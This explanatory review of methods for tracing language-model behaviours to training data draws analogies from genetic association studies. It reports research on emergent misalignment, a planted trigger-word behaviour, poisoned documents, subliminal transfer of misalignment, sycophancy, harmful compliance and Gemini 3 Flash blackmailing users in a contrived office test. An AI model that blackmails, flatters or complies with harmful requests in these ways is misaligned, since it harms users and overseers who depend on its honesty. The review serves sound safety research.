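The test needs the parents' DNA, which is hard to get for diseases of old age. *Transmission/Disequilibrium Tests Incorporating Unaffected Offspring* describes an alternative from 1998 that compares affected people with their unaffected siblings. For traits such as height, geneticists regress the difference between two siblings' heights on the difference in their allele counts.

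Family designs greatly reduce statistical power. Young, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing the sources of genotype-phenotype associations in humans*, point out that only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families, so a family study needs a substantially larger sample than an ordinary one. Large collections of families with genetic data are also uncommon.

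### Confounding that family designs leave in place

Many geneticists treat family-based estimates as unbiased. Veller and Coop (2024), in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, show that this is not quite right. Differences in environment between families do drop out, because chance decides which sibling gets which allele. But a parent passes on long stretches of chromosome, and other causal alleles may lie on the same stretch. The expected family-based estimate for a marker is

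(2/H) Σ (1 − 2cₗ)(Dₗ − D̃ₗ)αₗ,

where the sum runs over all causal loci l and αₗ is the effect at locus l. H is the share of parents with two different alleles at the marker, and cₗ is the probability that reshuffling separates the marker from locus l. Dₗ measures how strongly the two alleles go together on the same copy of a parent's chromosome, and D̃ₗ how strongly they go together on opposite copies.

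The term is zero for loci on different chromosomes, where cₗ is 1/2, but 80% of the difference remains for a locus with cₗ = 0.1. Veller and Coop therefore suggest interpreting the estimate as the average effect of transmitting a large chunk of chromosome.

This matters most when two populations have mixed recently. After a few generations, reshuffling has mostly broken up associations between chromosomes, but long ancestral blocks survive within them. Family and population studies are then similarly confounded. Assortative mating, the tendency to choose partners with related traits, affects family studies less than population studies. Veller and Coop calculate that it would inflate population estimates for height by about 25%, while the bias in family estimates is usually slight and disappears if mating patterns stay constant for long enough.

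Siblings also influence each other. If a fraction β of one sibling's trait carries over to the other, a sibling study estimates α/(1 + β) instead of the true effect α. With β = 0.25, the estimate is 20% too small. Also, if people volunteer partly because of a trait that their genes influence, the alleles in the sample are no longer a random draw from those their parents could have passed on.

These biases are often small for a single marker, but they can add up in scores that combine thousands of markers, as they did in the European height studies.

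### Random assignment and matched datasets

In the simplest experiment on training data, the researcher takes many copies of one base model and tosses a coin for each to decide whether its training set will include the feature. Supplier, base model and safety steps then can't differ systematically between the two groups. The researcher should keep every run in the analysis, because looking at the harm scores and then discarding runs that seem to have gone wrong would bring back the participation problem.

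Each run needs its own random seed, which sets the starting values of any new parameters and the order of the examples. If the harm rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and each group has n runs, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With σ = 4 percentage points and three runs per group, the 95% interval extends about 9 points either side of the estimate. Twelve runs per group reduce this to about 3.4 points. Grading more answers from the same few models doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between seeds.

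Researchers can also randomise individual examples by giving each one a 50% chance of entering each training set. The estimated effect of an example is the average harm rate of the runs that included it minus the average of those that did not. With 1,000 runs and the same σ, the standard error is about 0.25 points. But if 6,000 examples contributed equally to a harm rate of 45%, each would add less than 0.01 points, so it usually makes more sense to randomise groups of examples that share a feature.

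The two versions of the training set should differ as little as possible apart from the feature being tested. Deleting forum posts makes the dataset smaller and changes its mix of topics, so a better control replaces each post with other text from the same supplier, on the same topic and of the same length. Even then, the swap changes everything that forum posts have in common, including slang, short answers and perhaps bad advice, much like the chunk of chromosome that Veller and Coop describe. To separate these effects, the researcher would need further versions, such as posts with the advice corrected but the slang intact.

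Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe how to make such swaps in pretraining. They choose test questions that a model learned to answer at a known point in training, find documents that might have taught it the answers, replace those documents with unrelated ones, and repeat that part of the training from the last saved checkpoint. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose developers have published checkpoints and data.

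The reruns by Nadkarni and colleagues show why the comparison needs a retrained control. Repeating the same steps on the same data in the same order gave different results, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work across many processors. For one science test, they selected questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly at the end of the chosen stretch of training, so the original checkpoint scored 100% on them. Unaltered reruns of that stretch averaged 78.0%. Comparing an altered run with the original checkpoint would therefore have wrongly attributed 22 points of the drop to the replaced documents. They compared altered reruns with unaltered ones instead, and replacing the 1,000 best keyword matches for each question lowered the score from 78.0% to 65.3%.

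They also tested simple facts, such as which country a place is in. Replacing every document that mentioned both halves of a fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents) reduced accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half removed the learning completely, but meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other questions barely changed, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop.

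### A filtering test on OLMo 3

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad data "emergent misalignment", and they have since produced it with bad medical advice and several other kinds of data. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect.

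In 2026, J Rosser, Dohun Lee and colleagues used emergent misalignment to test methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and graded 100 answers to each of eight questions. Then they removed 6,000 examples, chosen in several ways, and retrained.

EK-FAC estimates each example's influence on the behaviour using gradients, which show how the example pushes the model's parameters. The activation method compares changes in the model's internal activity. The probe is a simple classifier trained on that activity. The LLM judge is a language model, Gemini Flash 3, that reads each example and scores it from −5 to 5.

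| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| Source label | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge did as well as the source label, but this does not show that it can detect harmful data, because all the risky advice came from one dataset and all the harmless chat from another. A filter that recognised the finance dataset by its topic, length or layout would have removed the same examples and achieved the same 0%, even if it could not tell good advice from bad. This is the overlap problem from the comparison of suppliers, because neither source supplied both risky and harmless examples.

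The judge was told to ignore the topic and look at how the assistant responded, so it may well have recognised bad advice, but the experiment can't confirm this. A better mixture would include sound financial advice in the style of the risky advice, and risky advice in the style of the chat data. The researcher could then see which examples the judge removed, and whether removing only the risky ones was enough.

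The activation method left more finance examples in place than EK-FAC did, yet the resulting model gave half as many misaligned answers. This suggests that the number of finance examples does not fully explain the misalignment. Either the activation method removed more influential examples, or the two training runs differed by chance.

### The same methods on ordinary fine-tuning data

Rosser, Lee and colleagues then applied these methods to ordinary data. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. To save money, they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data OLMo's developers had used. They looked for behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, using bold text and refusing requests.

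For each behaviour, they removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores, and later the highest 25%, and compared the retrained model with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, and often worse. In one longer series, they kept removing examples that the judge linked to both-sides answers. The behaviour declined, but no more than when they removed examples at random.

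Refusal was the exception, because removing the highest-scoring examples reduced it more than removing random examples did. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the other behaviours but not refusal. Adding the examples most associated with refusal to the coding data brought refusal back. This is stronger evidence than removal alone, because the same examples changed the behaviour in both directions.

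The most surprising result was that when Rosser, Lee and colleagues stripped the bold markers from their training data, the retrained model used bold as often as before. In the public discussion, another researcher reported a quick replication, done with the help of Anthropic's Claude, in which removing bold from the right data did reduce the behaviour. The researcher said the original experiment had altered only the coding data. The replication also did not reproduce the starting gap. Bold use had reportedly risen from 29% of answers before fine-tuning to 96% after it, but in the replication it was already 69% before fine-tuning with the standard chat format. The researcher warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and that the two sets of questions might differ. Until someone repeats the test with shared code, the bold result is weak evidence that formatting can't be filtered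 out.

Rosser, Lee and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly brought out behaviours the model already had. Mid-training had included about 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction-following, some of it closely related to the fine-tuning data. They tested their suspicion by cutting off a fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and letting the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviours. Only refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new.

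Validating feelings is a problem for this explanation because fine-tuning apparently taught the behaviour, yet filtering the data did not remove it. Perhaps many examples each taught a little of it, or the filtering methods picked the wrong examples. The results may also not carry over to full-scale training, since the model scored above zero on a test of whether it was acting like an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the fully fine-tuned OLMo model.

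### Differences within one bad dataset

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the research group EleutherAI, avoids the problem of the two sources. The researchers trained separately on three datasets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education, so within each dataset every example was bad and came from the same source. This let them ask whether some bad examples cause more emergent misalignment than others.

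Their main method, a form of EK-FAC, estimates the influence of training example z on a behaviour φ as

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on the example, ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An example scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. To compute ∇φ, they contrasted aligned and misaligned answers to the same questions, so that features common to all answers would cancel.

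They tested the scores by retraining OLMo 3 7B twelve times on each filtered dataset, using four starting points and three orderings of the data. After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. When they trained on only a tenth of the data, the rate was about 20 points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential tenth.

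The source can't explain these differences, because it was the same for every example. The answers' harmfulness explained only part of them. Choosing examples by their scores from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content, produced smaller differences. In a further test, half of the advice was good. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC, yet removing the top 20% of examples ranked by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more. So a method that is better at recognising bad examples is not necessarily better at finding the ones that contribute most to misalignment. Filtering studies should therefore report what happens after retraining as well as how many bad examples they caught.

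Paulo and colleagues could not say what made an example influential. Many high-scoring examples gave confident, absurd advice, such as explaining a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A typical low-scoring example recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But choosing training data by a language model's ratings of wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities had smaller effects than choosing it by influence score. Some examples may be more influential partly because they teach bad advice more effectively. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

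The ranking also depends on the model. Scores from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still worked, but less well. A developer who uses one model to find and remove harmful examples may therefore miss the ones that most affect another model.

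### Scores that reflect gradient size and sampling noise

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to rely on attribution scores alone. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (October 2026) tested whether they can do this during reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

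Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model learned this first from ten written examples and then from a bonus given to some early rollouts that contained QZXBT. In an earlier, closely matched version, retraining without those rollouts reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. The rollouts given the bonus were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and a good attribution method should find them.

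BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal's testing software, ranks the rollouts with several methods and checks how many of the top-ranked ones were boosted. For the standard methods, 38% to 42% were, against about 9% expected by chance. A control that ranked training steps only by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, scored 42.2%, 39.6% and 38.5% on the three seeds, beating every standard method on two of them.

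This happened because the training algorithm compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, and a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient. The planted bonus created differences in reward, which produced larger gradients in exactly the steps that contained boosted rollouts. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but within those steps they did no better than chance, partly because all rollouts from a step shared a single gradient.

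Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. Most rollouts now contained QZXBT, and those without it were unusual text for the model. A simple measure of each rollout's probability under the model predicted the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did. After adjustment for this measure, the main gradient method's AUC was 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal generated a fresh set of rollouts from the second model, the method's AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, close to chance. The strength of the planted behaviour also varied under identical settings, with the behaviour appearing on 8 to 20 of the 20 test prompts.

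Ranking by gradient size serves the same purpose here as a blind baseline in membership inference. If a ranking that ignores the behaviour does equally well, the attribution score's performance isn't evidence that it found the cause. Nautiyal recommends using this control, checking how probable the text is, and repeating the test with several seeds and sets of rollouts. The study covers one small model and one artificial behaviour, so it doesn't contradict Paulo and colleagues, whose scores predicted the results of retraining in ordinary fine-tuning. In Nautiyal's study, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens themselves pointed in the expected direction on all three seeds, so scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole answers.

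### When removing the suspects changes nothing

If removing examples and retraining leaves the behaviour unchanged, those examples could still be capable of causing it. The null result shows only that the model didn't need them to reach the same level of the behaviour, given everything else in the training set.

Suppose that m training examples have the same effect and that the harm rate is 50% × m/(m + 50). With 5,000 such examples, the rate is 49.5%. Removing a quarter of them lowers it to 49.3%, a change no realistic experiment could detect. Removing 90% lowers it only to 45.5%, and with only 50 examples left it is still 25%. Real data can behave similarly. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, training on a random 5% of the bad career advice, about 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it, so someone who deleted the other 95% would have wrongly concluded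 that the advice was harmless.

The tests on OLMo 3 removed at most 25% of the data in most comparisons. If the model's tendency to validate feelings depends on slight warmth in thousands of training answers, no list of the most suspect answers would include enough of them. Geneticists face a similar difficulty with traits that depend on many small genetic effects.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, introduced a known cause into the data by rewriting 5% of an ordinary training set to teach a model traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. The model acquired these traits. For broad, diffuse traits, removing the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than other remedies, such as adding an instruction during training explicitly asking for the trait.

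Researchers can make a null result more informative by removing the suspected examples in stages, up to all of them, and by adding them to data that doesn't produce the behaviour. If adding a few hundred to clean data produces the behaviour, they can cause it, even if removing some of them from the full set had no detectable effect. As a positive control, researchers can plant a known cause at a realistic strength, spread over as many examples as the suspected one, and check that the whole procedure detects it. The report should also give the confidence interval, because "no significant change" with three runs per group may be compatible with a drop of 9 points.

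### Cheaper experiments

Nadkarni and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint and repeated only 150 to 500 training steps at a time, which avoids most of the computation of pretraining. This can't show the effect of documents the model was trained on before the checkpoint, which may be one reason why so much of the learning survived.

Several experiments can also share one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten experiments while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They added fictional facts, leaked test answers, poisoned documents and other material, changing 1.8% of the data in total. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and gave similar results. The model answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments.

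This works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call them independent if the distribution of each outcome doesn't depend on which other experiments are in the run. In genetics, siblings influencing one another breaks the same kind of assumption. To check for independence beforehand, they continued training from an existing checkpoint with the data for one experiment at a time, at about 1% of the total, and measured the outcomes of all ten. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another. The check did detect known connections between benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

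Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when experiments target similar behaviours or change much of the data. Harmful output is difficult to test for both reasons. Forum text may make up a large share of a training set, and emergent misalignment shows that one kind of bad advice can affect answers on every topic. If forum text and bad medical advice were used in the same training run, researchers could not tell from a single harm rate which was responsible. Fictional facts are much easier to test, because researchers can insert a random half of them and compare the model's answers about the two halves.

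For harm, a factorial design is probably the better way to reduce the number of training runs. With three features, such as forum text, medical advice and British spelling, the researcher trains one model on each of the eight possible combinations. Each feature is present in four runs and absent from four, so all eight contribute to every estimate. Three separate experiments with four runs on each side would take 24 runs, or 16 if they shared the same controls. The factorial design can also show whether medical advice does more damage when combined with forum text, though eight runs would be enough to detect only a large difference.

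Retraining smaller models takes even less compute, but they may not show the effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that leaked test answers had more influence on larger models, and that their smallest model, with 179 million parameters, showed none of the mathematical skill they were trying to teach. A null result at that size would have provided little evidence about the larger models.

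## When the data source is itself a cause

A retraining test usually starts from a suspected part of the data, such as forum text or bad medical advice. But the data's source, whether a supplier or the model that wrote it, can also affect behaviour through properties that nobody has listed. A researcher who routinely adjusts for source will remove that effect from the results without examining it. Whether to adjust depends on how the source, the feature and the behaviour influence one another.

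### Causal diagrams for the source

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects. In the invented example of 200 models from suppliers A and B, forum text was harmless, and the supplier influenced both the feature and the outcome:

forum text ← supplier → failure

Here the supplier is a confounder. Adjusting for it with the backdoor formula is right, and the false gap of 18 points disappears.

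Now suppose that forum text does cause failures, and that the suppliers differ in nothing else that matters:

supplier → forum text → failure

Suppose 40% of models trained on forum text fail, and 10% of models trained without it, whichever supplier the data comes from. Supplier A includes forum text in 80 of its 100 training sets and supplier B in 20 of its 100, so 34% of A's models fail and 16% of B's. Customers who switched from A to B would reduce their failure rate by 18 percentage points. A researcher who held forum text constant would make the mistake epidemiologists call over-adjustment and estimate the supplier's effect as zero, because the whole effect passes through forum text.

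If the question is about forum text instead, adjusting for the supplier gives the right answer in this example, since the gap is 30 points at both suppliers. But the adjustment uses only the variation within suppliers. The chi-square statistic is 24.0 in the pooled table, and the stratified (CMH) statistic is 15.9. If the overlap between the suppliers is weak, the stratified test could miss even an effect this large.

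Adjustment can also bias the estimate when the record of the feature is crude. Suppose the spreadsheet has "yes" for any training set with forum text, but A's sets contain ten times as much of it as B's. A's models may fail more often because of the extra forum text, and an analyst who compares models within suppliers would attribute that difference to the supplier.

In the last diagram, the supplier acts through something that nobody measured:

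forum text ← supplier → unmeasured property → failure

This is the first diagram with one more step filled in. Adjusting for the supplier still correctly shows that forum text is harmless. But in the original example, A's models fail 40% of the time and B's fail 10% of the time. A researcher who reports only the finding about forum text leaves out this difference, which is the most useful result in the data. A developer could act on it by changing supplier, even without knowing what is wrong with A's text. The researcher would first have to check that the difference comes from A's data, and not from A's customers starting with a weaker base model or skipping a safety step.

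### Causal variants that follow ancestry

Plant geneticists know this loss of signal well from studying flowering time. Northern plants tend to flower late and share much of their ancestry, so an allele that delays flowering may be common in the north along with thousands of alleles that do not.

Zhao, Aranzana and colleagues (2007), in *An Arabidopsis Example of Association Mapping in Structured Samples*, scanned the genomes of 95 natural lines of the weed thale cress. Without correction, far too many markers were associated with flowering time. A mixed model that included kinship and population groups brought the false-positive rate close to the expected level.

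They then tested how the correction affected the ability to detect real effects. They chose real variants at random, added an artificial effect to the flowering times of the plants that carried each one, and repeated the scan. On average, the methods that removed more confounding also found more of the artificial effects, because there was less noise to hide them. But no method had much power to find effects that closely followed population structure.

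The gene FLC may be a real example of this. It is a central regulator of flowering, and five of the team's six experimental crosses showed a strong effect in the region around it. In the uncorrected scan, FLC had one of the strongest associations for many of the traits. The association weakened after correction because it came from an allele that many northern lines share. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the association is causal. They argue that methods for removing confounding should discount any allele shared by all or most of the northern lines, because its effect can't be separated in this sample from the effects of everything else those lines share.

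Crossing a northern plant with a southern one can separate the effect of a northern allele from that of the rest of the northern background. The descendants inherit random mixtures of the two genomes, so the allele occurs both with and without that background. Brachi, Faure and colleagues (2010), in *Linkage and Association Mapping of Arabidopsis thaliana Flowering Time in Nature*, grew nearly 20,000 plants outdoors over two winters, including 4,366 lines bred from 13 crosses. They used the crosses to identify causal variants that the corrected scans had lost and to help show which associations were false.

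Studies of flowering time in maize show both kinds of error. A review of crop genetics, *Genome-wide association studies*, cites a scan of 500 inbred lines that found only one gene for flowering time, and says that correction produces many false negatives for traits like this. A well-known 2001 study linked flowering time to the gene Dwarf8, but *Lessons from Dwarf8 on the Strengths and Weaknesses of Structured Association Mapping* concludes that the link was probably spurious because the correction had been too weak. So geneticists can't solve the problem by correcting less.

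### Replacing the teacher

When one model (the teacher) writes the answers that another model (the student) is trained on, developers can do something similar to a cross by keeping the prompts and changing the teacher.

In June 2026, the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an experiment of this kind in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers.) A companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, traces many of Gemini's safety-related traits to this stage. The team studied three of them in Gemini 3 Flash:

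- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail: the model uses compromising information as a threat in a contrived office scenario.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, an open model that showed none of these traits as strongly. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the prompts with four sets of answers. One set was OLMo's original training answers, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

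Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the other teachers. The prompts and the student were the same each time, so the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual fine-tuning data to the OLMo prompts, and the choice of teacher hardly mattered. An analysis that recorded only "Gemini data" or "OLMo data" could not have distinguished the effect of the prompts from that of the teacher.

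To find out which answers mattered, the team mixed the two sets. When they used Gemini's answers for randomly chosen prompts, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the data. They then used an automatic grader to select subsets of prompts, including 734 where either set of answers mentioned a date and 540 where either set involved role-play. The table shows the pattern for date confusion with the date prompts, and blackmail followed the same pattern with the role-play prompts.

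| Answers to the matching prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Present |
| OLMo | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Present |
| Prompts dropped | OLMo | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's answers on 5% to 7% of the prompts therefore removed the trait, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. A developer who tried only filtering would have concluded that the date prompts were unrelated to date confusion. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues found a similar failure of filtering with OLMo 3.

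The team's explanation is that related behaviour "leaks in" when the clearest examples are gone. The remaining Gemini answers are consistent with a model that doubts the date, and nothing in the data contradicts that behaviour. With replacement, the student also trains on hundreds of answers that contradict it by handling dates normally. Replacement therefore isn't a pure test of whether Gemini's answers on those prompts were necessary, because it adds counterexamples as well as removing those answers. The first row of the table is better evidence that those answers can cause the trait, because adding them to OLMo's data was enough to produce it.

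The blackmail results are harder to interpret. Nearly every subset affected the blackmail rate, even a subset of only 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that the student learns this tendency. They also warn that the reason OLMo doesn't blackmail is probably that it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity. However, Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than in other runs, and blackmailed least often when it did notice, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The team describes the work as informal and preliminary, and each mixture seems to have had only one training run.

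### Filtering by example and by generator

In preference tuning, each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO).

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a side effect of preference tuning in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Before the tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests whether or not they came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Afterwards, it often complied when the request included such an instruction. On one request for a message spreading false information about a competitor, compliance rose from 0% to 95%.

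They built a probe from 150 prompts on which the behaviour had changed. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's average internal activity on the old refusal from that on the new, compliant answer, then averaged these differences into one direction. For each training pair, they subtracted the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the chosen one, and they ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction. In the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused.

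The training set had about 378,000 pairs of answers, written by 20 language models (the generators). GPT-4o, a stronger model, had graded the answers to each prompt. The highest-graded answer became the chosen answer, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected answer. Xiao and Aranguri changed this dataset in three ways and retrained.

| Change to the preference data | Pairs affected | Fall in harmful compliance |
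|---|---|---|
| Remove the highest-ranked pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving the four worst generators | Not stated; about 139,000 (37%) if all 20 contributed equally | 84% |

The generator filter produced the larger reduction, but it probably removed several times as much data. It dropped a pair if either answer came from one of the four generators. If every generator had written an equal share, the filter would have kept (16/20) × (15/19), or 63%, of the pairs. On that assumption, the probe achieved three quarters of the reduction with about a fifth of the deletions. A fair comparison would also need a run that removed four generators chosen at random, to show how much of the 84% comes from having less preference data.

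The two filters are not independent either. Xiao and Aranguri picked the four generators by counting how many of each generator's chosen answers were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They did this with four rankings, and each produced a different set of four generators. The 84% seems to be the best of the four results, so some of that advantage could be luck.

The result fits two of the causal diagrams. Some generators may comply with harmful requests more often, and GPT-4o may have rewarded them for following the formatting instruction. In that case, the generator acts through a visible feature, and adjusting for generator would hide part of a real effect. Alternatively, the four generators' harmless answers may also push the student towards compliance, through a property the probe does not capture.

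A comparison within generators would help to distinguish these explanations. Each pair has two authors, so all pairs in a stratum should have the same author for the chosen answer and the same author for the rejected one. With 20 generators there are 380 combinations, each with about 1,000 pairs if they are equally common. The researcher could remove the highest-ranked pairs in every stratum while keeping each generator's share of the data unchanged. If compliance still falls by much more than after random removal, the content of the pairs matters regardless of who wrote them. The researcher could also do the opposite, removing the four generators' low-ranked pairs and keeping their high-ranked ones. If compliance falls, the generators have an effect that the ranking does not capture.

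Later work supports the view that visible content matters for this behaviour. Ai2 (2026), which develops OLMo, reports that Goodfire traced part of a similar rise in harmful compliance in OLMo 3 to individual pairs in which the chosen answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Sycophancy in OLMo 3 is a clearer case where the effect of the data source is itself the finding. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions that they could answer correctly, then objected to the answer, for example with "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% of the time afterwards.

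In nearly half of the preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test. When Blank and colleagues trained the student on this part of the data alone, the student's sycophancy rate was 35%. When they reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

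Yet they found hardly anything in the text to explain this. Only 11 conversations in the dataset included a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model giving in to a false one. A grader found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. They also tried Xiao and Aranguri's probe method, which had worked for harmful compliance, but removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy, probably because no small set of pairs was responsible for the effect. Training on a random 75,000 pairs was enough to reproduce it.

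To test whether the teachers' sycophancy predicts the student's, 15 students were trained on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But larger models were usually more sycophantic, and each pair came from a single model family, so this ratio may partly reflect a difference in size or general ability. The experiments show that the choice of teachers causes the change, but not which property of their answers is responsible.

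A fixed pair of generators also makes it impossible to separate features from authorship. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single irrelevant feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which answer is the chosen one. If the feature occurs in a share p₁ of one generator's answers and p₂ of the other's, and the two write independently, the best accuracy is

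1/2 + |p₁ − p₂|/2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a student can identify the chosen answer 70% of the time from bullet points alone. More data from the same two models will not change this. With many generators in both roles, the differences partly cancel, unless better models generally use more bullet points.

The choice of generators also affected how useful the training was. Curci and colleagues tuned a small OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different answers. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points with answers from many models ranked by a judge, but fell by 0.1 points on average with answers from fixed pairs of models. They attribute the difference to the tuned model learning the generators' stylistic habits instead of quality.

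### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can even pass on a trait through data unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only numbers in a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on them. This student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The same happened with other animals and with trees, and a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through correct, harmless-looking solutions to mathematics problems.

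Neither human readers nor language models could reliably find signs of the trait in the data, so filtering by content can't be expected to remove it.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. A simplified version assumes that the student starts with parameters θ, that the teacher has parameters θ + Δ for some small change Δ, and that the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one small training step changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The product of this step with Δ is proportional to

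ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves closer, whatever the training text is about. The argument requires both models to start from the same parameters. If they don't, the student has a different matrix J, and the product can be negative.

Their experiments fit this condition. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. Among different models, transfer occurred only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were probably developed from the same checkpoint. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, for three animals.

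Google DeepMind's team cites the different starting parameters of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as a reason to doubt that subliminal learning explains their results. They add that a simple transfer of traits would not explain why students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

The first argument has since weakened. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences for animals can pass between small models with different starting parameters, training data and even architectures, though the effect was much smaller than between copies of the same model. When 160-million-parameter Pythia students learned from numbers written by a copy of the same model, 97% favoured the target animal more than any control student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training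 data both differed, only 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points.

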